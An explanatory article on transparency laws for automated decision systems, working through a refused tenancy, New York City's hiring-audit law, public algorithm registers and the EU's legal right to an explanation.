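# Transparency requirements for machine-learning systems and whether affected people can use the information

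## What transparency rules disclose, and what a person could do with it

Transparency requirements for machine-learning systems are legal rules that oblige organisations to tell people about the software that helps decide about them. A machine-learning system is built around a model, in effect a long formula, whose weights come from patterns in past records. Banks use such systems to sort loan applicants, employers to rank candidates, landlords to screen tenants and public agencies to check benefit claims. The rules differ widely in what they make these organisations disclose, but their supporters tend to defend them by arguing that a person who knows how a decision was made can do something about it. How often that happens depends heavily on what information the person got and what options they had.

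### A refused tenancy

In May 2021 the managers of an apartment complex in Malden, Massachusetts, turned down an application from Mary Louis, a security guard. Her screening score was 324, and she needed 443. According to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), the 11-page screening report gave her score and a recommendation to decline, but did not explain how the score was produced or what it meant. Louis had a reference from her landlord of 17 years and a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays about 69% of her rent directly to the landlord. When she offered her references, a staff member replied, "we do not accept appeals".

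Louis and another refused applicant, Monica Douglas, sued. Their *Amended Complaint* (2022) describes how the decision worked. It is one side's account, though it draws on marketing material from SafeRent Solutions, the company that sold the scores. The model's inputs were credit history (including debts unrelated to rent), bankruptcy records and evictions, but not the voucher. It computed a score between 200 and 800, meant to rank applicants by how well they would keep to a lease. The landlord chose the threshold, the minimum score for approval, in consultation with SafeRent. SafeRent is the developer, and Metropolitan Management Group, which ran the complex and used the score to choose tenants, is the deployer. Louis is the affected person because the decision was about her, though she never used the software. SafeRent's marketing describes the tool as "rules-based", with factors weighted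 by how well they predict the outcome of a lease. That puts it at the simple end of this family of systems, though an applicant could hardly tell it from a more complex one.

SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders, or making recommendations about them, for five years. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the score discriminated. According to The Guardian, the management company told Louis that the software alone had rejected her, while SafeRent's report indicated that the management company had set the threshold. These conflicting accounts left it unclear which organisation Louis should challenge.

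### Affected people, end-users and experts

Writing on AI transparency often uses "the user" for people in very different positions. The end-user in Louis's case was the leasing agent who ordered the report and read the result. Agents may know very little. The *Amended Complaint* reproduces an email in which staff at another property wrote that they did not know why applicants failed, only that the score was too low. End-users need to know when to distrust a score and whether they may override it, because scores are common and influential. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) draws on surveys of more than 1,000 renters and 400 landlords. Almost two-thirds of the Californian landlords had received reports with some AI-generated score or recommendation, and landlords often relied more on the score than on the underlying background report.

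Regulators, auditors and researchers can use source code, training data and error rates, which would be of little help to most rejected tenants. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency you can trust* that disclosure has to fit its recipient for this reason. They also object that the law, by informing individuals by default, leaves them to assess the risks and challenge the decision themselves.

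Some definitions of transparency suit one audience but not another. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (Schelenz, Segal and Gal, 2020) defines transparency as disclosure that users can understand and that shows them why the system produced an outcome. Its list of good practice adds that users should be able to act on the information. The paper tests its checklist on Facebook, Netflix, YouTube, Spotify and Amazon. A Netflix subscriber who dislikes a recommendation can ignore it or change a setting. Louis had no setting to change, so findings about subscribers may not apply to people in her position.

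### Kinds of disclosure

Disclosures differ in when they reach people and how much they cover. Felzmann and colleagues distinguish prospective transparency, which is information about a system before it processes anyone's data, from retrospective transparency, which is an account of how and why the system reached a particular decision.

A general notice is prospective. It tells applicants that a system is or will be in use, perhaps with a sentence on its purpose, and everyone gets the same text. A public register is also about systems and not persons, but it addresses anyone who cares to look, including journalists and people who have not applied for anything. Data access works differently because the person has to ask: on request, the organisation hands over the personal data it holds on them, before or after a decision. An explanation is retrospective and covers a single case. (Which of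 these the law now demands, and how an organisation gets an explanation out of a model, are subjects for later sections.)

Disclosures of the same kind can differ in content. The journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos sorts that content into three layers: the human involvement, the data, and the model with its inferences (reported in Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido 2023, *State of the Evidence*). Public discussion tends to focus on the model, but in Louis's case the human layer mattered at least as much, because a person chose the cutoff score of 443.

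### What a person could do with the information

There are roughly six things an affected person could do, and each calls for different information.

| Action | What the person needs to know | Example for a rejected renter |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the system or opt out | Before applying: that a system is in use, and what the alternative is | Which landlords use scores; whether a human review is available |
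| Correct wrong data | The data itself, its source, and who can amend it | The eviction record on file and the company that supplied it |
| Contest the decision | The grounds, the standard the decision should meet, and who can reverse it | That the score left out the voucher; who set the minimum |
| Change their circumstances (recourse) | Which inputs count, by how much, and the threshold | Which debt to pay off and how many points that would add |
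| Complain to an authority | The names of deployer and developer, and the rule they may have broken | Which company made the score; which agency handles housing discrimination |
| Join others | That other people had the same treatment, and what they have in common | Rejection rates by race and by voucher use |

Louis's refusal email invited her to contact the screening company if she believed that information in the report was incorrect. This option for correction didn't help her, because she knew her credit was poor and did not dispute it. In a later email, the staff suggested she re-apply when she felt that the outcome would be different. This offered her recourse without the information she needed to use it, since she was 119 points short and did not know how many points she would gain by paying off a credit card. She wanted to contest the decision on the ground that 16 years of punctual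 rent payments and a voucher were better evidence of what kind of tenant she was than her card debt.

A Somerville non-profit that joined the suit helps voucher holders find homes, but its advocates cannot confidently send clients to landlords who use SafeRent. According to the *Amended Complaint*, the largest management companies, which have the most units, are also the most likely to use such scores. A renter who knows about the system and avoids it therefore gives up a large part of the market.

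Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table concerns figures on many people, which an individual has no means of collecting. Louis needed such figures to show that Black and Hispanic voucher holders scored lower than white applicants as a group, which was the central claim of her lawsuit. No explanation of a single decision, however good, could have shown this.

### The action cycle

The standard account of when disclosure works predates the debate about AI. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared eight American policies that force organisations to publish facts about their products or practices, on matters from company accounts to toxic emissions. They describe an action cycle in which a rule compels an organisation to publish information, users take it in and change what they do, and the organisation notices and changes its own behaviour in response. In their terms,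 a policy has effects once users act differently, but it is effective only if the organisations' response significantly advances the policy's aim. A nutrition label would have an effect without being effective if shoppers switched to cookies with less sugar and fat, then ate so many more of them that the benefit disappeared.

The cycle starts only if people build the information into how they already make choices, which Fung and colleagues call embedding. The information must be useful for their own goals, available in a convenient form when and where they make the choice, and understandable to them.

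Their model case was Los Angeles County, where since 1998 restaurants have had to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5% after the grades were introduced. Revenue, which had not responded to hygiene scores before, was now about 5% higher for a restaurant with an A than for one with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Inspection scores could have risen because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient, but the fall in illness pointed to cleaner kitchens.

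Later work has cast doubt on that figure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from a peak around 1994. When they ran the original calculation on other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same "effect". Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal, under the same title. They stood by the fall relative to the rest of California, but conceded that it is statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have affected neighbouring counties too. That is possible,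 but similar falls across the region would also be expected if the grades had no effect on illness.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those stand. More recently, *Digitizing Disclosure* also found that when the review site Yelp began to show hygiene scores in San Francisco, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants, and restaurants that received a prominent alert became less likely to receive another. Henderson (2022), in *Displaying Restaurant Inspection Grades Linked to Fewer Foodborne Illness Outbreaks*, reports research that associates posted grades with fewer outbreaks, although health departments that post grades may differ in other ways too. Some of the rise in scores may have come from inspectors growing more lenient over time, for which the Transparency Policy Project cites some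 evidence. People do respond to a simple grade at the door, and restaurants seem to respond to people, but it is not settled whether the Los Angeles grades, the showcase example of disclosure, made anyone healthier.

Diners who see a C can also eat elsewhere, and the restaurant loses the sale. Louis had no such leverage over Metropolitan, which had already turned her down, and she ended up in an apartment that cost her $200 a month more. Fung and colleagues found the same limit in workplace labels on hazardous chemicals, which had little impact partly because many workers found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade managers to use something else.

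But the cycle can also work outside the market. Community groups have used published mortgage data to press banks about their lending, and a refused applicant would probably act in a similar way, through an appeal, a complaint, a lawsuit or organised pressure. This usually involves someone else's help. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) stresses the role of third parties in translating and acting on disclosures, and warns that they may have agendas of their own.

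### Where the information can fail

For someone in Louis's position, it helps to break the cycle into smaller steps. Information leads to a result only if every step succeeds.

1. The organisation issues it. Often people never learn that an algorithm had any part in the decision. SafeRent published the broad categories of data it used and kept the weights to itself.
2. It is true. Attorneys, advocates and counsellors who answered a survey by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reported a high rate of errors in tenant screening, and eviction records were a particular problem, according to NCLC's *New Report Examines How Abuse and Bias in Tenant Screening Harm Renters*.
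3. The person notices it. A card in a restaurant window does better here than a searchable database with the same grades.
4. The person understands it. Workers grasped only about 60% of the chemical safety sheets in a study that Fung and colleagues cite.
5. It is usable, meaning that it fits something the person can still do. A renter who finds an error must take it to the screening company, which has 30 days to respond, and The Markup points out that the landlord may have let the apartment by then.
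6. The person acts on it. Voucher holders in Massachusetts have 120 days to find a home before they must ask for an extension, so a long dispute with one landlord can be a bad use of their time even if they are right.
7. Somebody answers. Respondents in the NCLC survey said that disputing errors had no impact because landlords ignored the disputes.

Losses at these steps compound. For illustration, if information got through each step four times out of five, independently of the others, it would get through all seven about 21% of the time (0.8 to the seventh power). If it never gets through one of the steps, success at the others makes no difference. A clear explanation would have raised Louis's chances at step four, but she would still have faced the refusal to hear appeals at step seven.

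The case of Douglas, the other plaintiff, shows that the last step can fail. Her refusal letter did give reasons, citing an unsatisfactory credit history and a housing-court record. She responded to them in an appeal, explaining that she had been evicted because a landlord wanted the unit for a relative, but the appeal failed. She then drafted a new appeal with a local tenants' group, City Life/Vida Urbana, and the property accepted her.

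### How the demand for transparency grew

In the United States, the idea of requiring transparency dates back at least to the credit legislation of the 1970s. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made lenders publish demographic data on their lending to reduce discrimination, and community groups and regulators were the main users of the data. In Europe, the idea came through data protection. Felzmann and colleagues trace the requirement to a 2009 conference of privacy commissioners in Madrid. The 2012 proposal for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) included it, and it is now one of the law's core principles.

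Scholars had asked search engines for disclosure by 2000, but "algorithmic transparency" became a common phrase only in the mid-2010s, as Valderrama and colleagues recount. France legislated in 2016, and Canada issued a directive on automated decisions in 2019. By then ethics guidelines for AI were multiplying. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 of them and found that transparency was the most common principle. Fjeld and colleagues found transparency and explainability in 94% of a set of 36. Writers still disagree about what transparency means. Some use the word only for the release of information, while others include outside testing of the system. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the version closest to Louis's problem, under which the people affected by a system should get information that lets them challenge its results.

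## Notices, labels and public registers issued before a decision

An organisation can describe a system in a privacy policy, on a chatbot's screen, beside a job advertisement or in a public register before using it to make decisions about people. A person like Mary Louis could not learn from such a general description which of her debts lowered her score the most. It might help her avoid the system, ask for an alternative or complain to an authority, if she finds it in time and can go elsewhere.

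### Australia: a paragraph in the privacy policy

From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some others must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty comes from Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9. The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), published by the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), explains when it applies. The agency or organisation has to have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The program has to use personal information about a person, and it has to be reasonable to expect that the decision will significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

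"Computer program" covers more than machine learning. One of OAIC's examples is a spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, where staff rely on the score to decide whom to help first. The formula is covered because the score is a key factor in that decision, whereas a formula that only calculates a caller's age from a date of birth is not. Human sign-off doesn't necessarily take a system out of scope either. According to HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, a law firm's summary, an employer may have to disclose software that recommends annual bonuses even if a manager approves every amount.

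An organisation in scope must publish the kinds of personal information its program uses, the kinds of decisions the program makes alone and the kinds it helps with. A recruiter might write that software uses qualifications, employment history and interview answers to shortlist applicants. The recruiter need not publish the software's weights, and the OAIC confirms that organisations can leave out commercially confidential details. The duty applies to every decision made after the start date, even if the organisation collected the data earlier, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*.

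OAIC acknowledges that the federal duty gives nobody a right to contest a decision or request information, and that the organisation need not notify anyone. Since 1 July 2026, Western Australia has required the bodies it regulates to notify people of significant automated decisions, give them information on request and let them ask for human intervention. OAIC defends the weaker federal rule on the grounds that people who know about a system can better use their rights under other laws, for example by complaining of discrimination or seeking review of a government decision. That is reasonable, but it only helps people who open the privacy policy and recognise their own situation in a list of "kinds".

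Some people would have no reason to open the privacy policy that contains the disclosure. In one of the OAIC's invented cases, a job site shows an engineering firm's advertisement mainly to men because most of the firm's engineers are men. Rafqa, a graduate engineer, never sees it. The OAIC asks readers whether this counts as a decision. If it does, Rafqa might have to find the disclosure in the privacy policy of a firm whose vacancy she doesn't know about.

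A regulator can read policies more systematically, and Lander & Rogers' *Australian Privacy Law Update* describes OAIC doing so in a "compliance sweep". But when a document does not mention automated decisions, it is hard to know whether the organisation makes them. In October 2025 OAIC looked at what 23 government agencies, all with legal authority to automate decisions, had published under freedom-of-information law. Four disclosed that they automated decisions, and outside sources suggested that two more did so without disclosing it. OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 did.

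### The European Union: labels on chatbots and generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires developers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. According to a summary by the law firm COBALT, developers must also put a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark, on synthetic images, audio, video and text, and deployers must disclose deep fakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

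A customer who knows she is talking to a chatbot can double-check its answers or ask for a person, if one is available. But Article 50 mostly covers conversations and content. The chatbot rule would not require a bank that labels its chatbot correctly to tell her that a model will score the loan application she has just typed in.

Article 26 of the Act requires that people be told when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply to recruitment and credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. According to COBALT, systems already on the market by then must meet the new requirements only if their design changes substantially, and the amending regulation does not clarify what "substantial" means. An employer that keeps using an old screening tool might therefore never have to give its applicants this notice.

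### New York City: notices and audits for hiring tools

Colorado and California combine pre-use notices with rights that apply after the decision, but New York City's Local Law 144 relies almost entirely on publication. The law has been in effect since July 2023, long enough for outsiders to evaluate it. It covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or sort candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex, and must post the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool, either in the job advertisement or by letter or email.

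The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The law is meant to work through the same action cycle as the restaurant grades. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the theory is that applicants would make informed choices about where to apply, and employers would respond by adopting fairer tools.

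To test whether applicants could find the documents, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found few of the documents.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
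|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit report and a notice. The true number of notices is probably higher, because the students did not submit applications and would have missed any notice that an employer emails to applicants. This does not affect the count of audit reports, which employers must post on a website. The sample also leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so a search among warehouses or supermarkets could have found different results.

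The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. The documents were in page footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, among similar-looking privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents that students took for audit reports actually were audit reports. The audit reports they found were mostly tables with little explanation. Employers don't have to explain that a lower ratio means a more unequal result. Only three notices mentioned what types of data the tool used. Consumer Reports, which helped with the study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers "can't be expected to find or make use of" these documents.

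### Why a missing notice is impossible to interpret

The compliance rate cannbe calculated from the 14 reports from 267 employers (5%), because the law binds only employers that use a covered tool, and each employer judges for itself whether it does. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies could buy the same résumé-ranking software, and only the one whose recruiters gave the ranking the most weight would have to provide its applicants with an audit. Outsiders cannot see how recruiters weigh a score, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's judgment about whether its tool is covered.

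The compliance rate is therefore unknown, because the number of employers using covered tools is unknown. The rate would be about 5% if all 267 employers used them, and 100% if only the 14 that posted audits did. The students' counts are consistent with any rate in that range. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance" and stress that it is a description of what the public knows, not a judgment of any employer.

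The researchers list seven things that a missing document could mean. The employer may have no such tool, may send its notices by email, or may have posted the document where nobody finds it. It may not have heard of the law, may believe that its tool falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the result private. An applicant who finds no notice can't tell which of these is true, so she doesn't know whether software will score her. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and they may well be right.

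Some evidence suggests that employers are less likely to publish unfavourable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may in fact produce similar results across groups, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall short of 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began, though it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York. Employers also have a financial reason to withhold poor results. Not publishing risks a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case that costs far more. If employers do withhold audits for this reason, job seekers who read the published ones get too favourable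 a picture of hiring software in general.

### Enforcement by complaint

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's law on AI hiring tools, but mostly waits for complaints. New York State's comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

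*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, reports only two real complaints in two years. That could mean that few employers break the law, but it could equally mean that applicants can't tell when an employer breaks it or can't get through when they try to report it.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, the 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits, so the review could find faulty audits but not missing ones. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but given how the law works, it would be unlikely to see any even if employers were not complying.

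The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions for complainants and closer checks of posted audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law does not give the department the power to do this, but the comptroller's auditors thought it did.

The department has become more aggressive since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns clients about a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, through *Local Law No. 25* (2026). More investigators should help with faulty audits, but to deal with missing ones they would have to find out from inside a company how its recruiters use a score. Wright and colleagues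 would instead have the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it, and have employers file their audits in one public place. Employers could then no longer leave out an audit because they consider their tool unimportant, though a missing audit could still mean that the employer has no tool.

### A notice without an alternative

An applicant who reads the notice can request an alternative selection process, which DLA Piper describes as a right to "opt out". Wright and colleagues point out that this right gives applicants little, because the employer does not have to provide an alternative unless another law requires one, as disability law may. Applicants not covered by such a law must either accept the tool or not apply.

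Not applying is a poor option for people who need the job, and it gets worse as more employers in their trade adopt similar software. Voucher holders in Massachusetts had the same problem with the large landlords. Even applicants with a real choice can't compare an audited tool with the recruiters who would otherwise read their applications, because no law makes employers publish the recruiters' impact ratio. If the tool's ratio is a poor 0.75, the recruiters' might be lower still. Disclosure can also put off the people it should protect. Wright and colleagues cite research in which statements about equal opportunity reduced applications from minority job seekers.

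Applicants with a disability can still use such a notice to request an accommodation that the law entitles them to. Others can keep a copy, which may later be their only evidence that software played a part in a refusal and their starting point for a complaint.

The duty can also change what employers do even if applicants read nothing. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring tools elsewhere but had dropped them for New York jobs because of Local Law 144. They think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. It is hard to know whether applicants to that company fared better with human reviewers.

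### Public registers and their readers

Someone who claims a public benefit has even less choice than a job seeker, since usually only one office pays it. Governments have responded with registers, including those Helsinki and Amsterdam opened in September 2020, which had a plain-language page on each system's purpose, data, human oversight and risks. Amsterdam's early entries included a system that helped staff decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate first.

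The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, is a common template for public bodies. Each record has a short description for general readers and a longer technical section on who owns the tool, what data it uses, how it fits into the decision and what could go wrong. Research with members of the public influenced this two-part format. Since 2024, central government departments have had to publish records on tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. This requirement is government policy, not statute, so a department does not break the law merely by omitting a tool. A claimant who finds a record can learn that a tool exists, which body is responsible for it and where to send a question, but the record contains nothing about her own case.

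A register is only as complete as the reports agencies send in. New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools under another law, Local Law 35, and the March 2026 edition had a record number of entries. The state comptroller still criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own systems, according to City & State (2026). Someone who doesn't find a tool on the list is in much the same position as the Cornell students.

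It is doubtful that claimants look at public registers at all. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rotterdam's audit office concluded it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. Other reviews have found register entries that contain too little information to be useful or are too technical for citizens to follow. One response is that registers should mainly serve intermediaries such as journalists, researchers, advocates and ombudsmen, who can understand the entries and act on behalf of others.

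In New York, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 bias audit reports covering 116 audits and analysed them together, which no job seeker would do. They could only collect reports that employers had made public. Research cited by de Troya and colleagues found that having to fill in a register also disciplines government agencies, because they must take stock of their systems and the risks.

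De Troya and colleagues examined how well one Dutch city's register works for such intermediaries. The register listed 18 systems in use and two that the city had retired. The study focused on Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. Avola is a rule engine, not a machine-learning system, so it should be among the easier systems to describe. Staff from two advocacy organisations and a municipal ombudsman's office reviewed its entry in workshops. The study's eight participants included city staff but no welfare claimants. It therefore provides evidence about what expert readers need, but not about how many people read registers.

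The register entry for Avola covered the data, the legal articles behind the rules, the caseworker's final say, and the ways to complain or request documents. The advocates expected experts like themselves to use freedom-of-information requests far more than claimants would. They could not work out how the city handled complaints in practice, or whether caseworkers under time pressure felt free to disagree with Avola. An ombudsman's researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The researcher was more interested in how a decision affected the citizen than in how the system worked.

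The entry also recorded a "yes" for whether the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and on fundamental rights, but it didn't include the findings. City staff let de Troya and colleagues read the fundamental rights assessment. Its answer to a question about how the city measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Publishing the whole assessment would have helped the advocates and the ombudsman see that gap, but they still could not have learned how often Avola was wrong, because the city did not track it.

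## The legal right to an explanation after a decision

Notices and registers give everyone the same description of a system. Once an organisation has refused someone, several laws entitle that person to information about their own case. These laws differ in which decisions they cover, who must answer and how much of the reasoning the answer must include. The European Union's right is the most ambitious, and a dispute over a €10 phone contract established what it means. American borrowers have had a narrower right since the 1970s. Further rules in Colorado and California take effect on 1 January 2027.

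### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR's rules on explanation appear in several articles. Articles 13 and 14 apply before a decision. An organisation that collects data from a person (Article 13), or gets it from another source such as a credit agency (Article 14), must tell that person if it makes automated decisions and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets the person ask for the same information later, along with a copy of their own data. Under Article 12, the answer must be concise, plain and easy to access. Organisations normally have a month to reply and cannot charge for it.

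Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

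Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank whose staff genuinely weigh a score against other evidence falls outside it, and can argue that it need not explain the score's logic. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected that argument, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The ruling would make it harder for a company like SafeRent, if it operated in the EU, to leave the explanation to the landlord.

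For years it was unclear whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of its preamble, which is not binding by itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that no such right existed. They reasoned that because Articles 13 and 14 require meaningful information about the logic before a decision is made, the identical words in Article 15 could only mean a general description of the system. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that a general description often does not.

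### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice settled the question for decisions under Article 22. The applicant, CK, wanted a mobile phone contract at €10 a month, but the operator refused her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. D&B went to court, claiming that it had trade secrets to protect, and lost in October 2019. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the judges found that she could not have worked out from this how it had arrived at her score. D&B then sent her nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying D&B had already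 told her enough.

She sued again. The Vienna court had to work out what exactly D&B should hand over, and appointed an expert, who drew up a list:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same points

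The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her case.

### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice reasoned that, when a decision is solely automated, the main purpose of the information provided under Article 15 is to let people use their Article 22 rights to give their point of view and contest the decision. People who could not first understand the reasons for a decision would not get the full protection of those rights. The court therefore concluded that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

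That purpose also rules some answers out. D&B could not discharge its duty by sending CK a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in such a way that she can understand which of her data it used. The complexity of a model is no excuse. The word "actually" matters too, since a neat account that doesn't match what the system did would fail the test. (D&B had sent CK a score that showed very good credit, a discrepancy that belongs to a later section.)

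The Court of Justice suggested that, for a credit profile like hers, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ to change the decision.

How far this would help CK depends on which difference D&B chose to describe. If D&B told her that she would have got the contract with an address across town, she could contest the refusal by arguing that her street is poor evidence of whether she pays her bills. But this wouldn't help her qualify next time, because she would be unlikely to move house for a €10 phone contract. If D&B told her instead that she needed another €200 a month in income, she would have a target but much weaker grounds for contesting the refusal. The judgment does not specify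 which changes a company has to describe.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must allow a challenge in a "real, profound and promising way". The Court of Justice did not adopt that test and required only that people can exercise their rights "effectively". It treated checking the accuracy of personal data as a matter for the separate right to see that data. If a company claims an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

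### The Dutch draft guidance

On 21 April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on how organisations should explain automated decisions to the people affected. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations would give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, covering the categories of data and the overall weight of the factors. On request, they would add a personal explanation covering the data they used about that person, the weight of each factor in that decision, any intermediate scores or categories, and how the data relate to the outcome.

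This goes further than what the Court of Justice thought might be enough for CK. The draft lists "what would have to change" comparisons as a technique for complex models, but warns that organisations may need to supplement them.

The authority recommends layered explanations. People would first see the decision, what it means for them, which data mattered most and what rights they have, and could then click through to the detail. Organisations should avoid words such as "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found unclear. If they hold something back to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, they need a concrete reason and must tell the person that the explanation is limited and why.

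Comments closed on 26 May 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared yet. A final version would still be only one national authority's view, and a court could disagree with it. Companies still have reason to take that view seriously. *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the authority fined Uber €825 million in August over automated deactivations of drivers' accounts.

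### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, and this one covers decisions in which a human had the final say. An affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An employer whose recruiters choose from a software-ranked shortlist would owe rejected candidates an explanation.

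The right applies only if the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems on that list. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III does not mention private tenant screening, although a score built on credit history, like Mary Louis's, might count as credit scoring.

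Under Article 86, an affected person can claim an explanation only from the deployer, not the developer, even if the deployer barely understands the product it bought. The article sets no deadline for the answer and gives no right to have the decision reviewed. It also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR.

It is hard to establish whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. On paper, the right has existed since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, but it changed the start date only for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation did not amend it.
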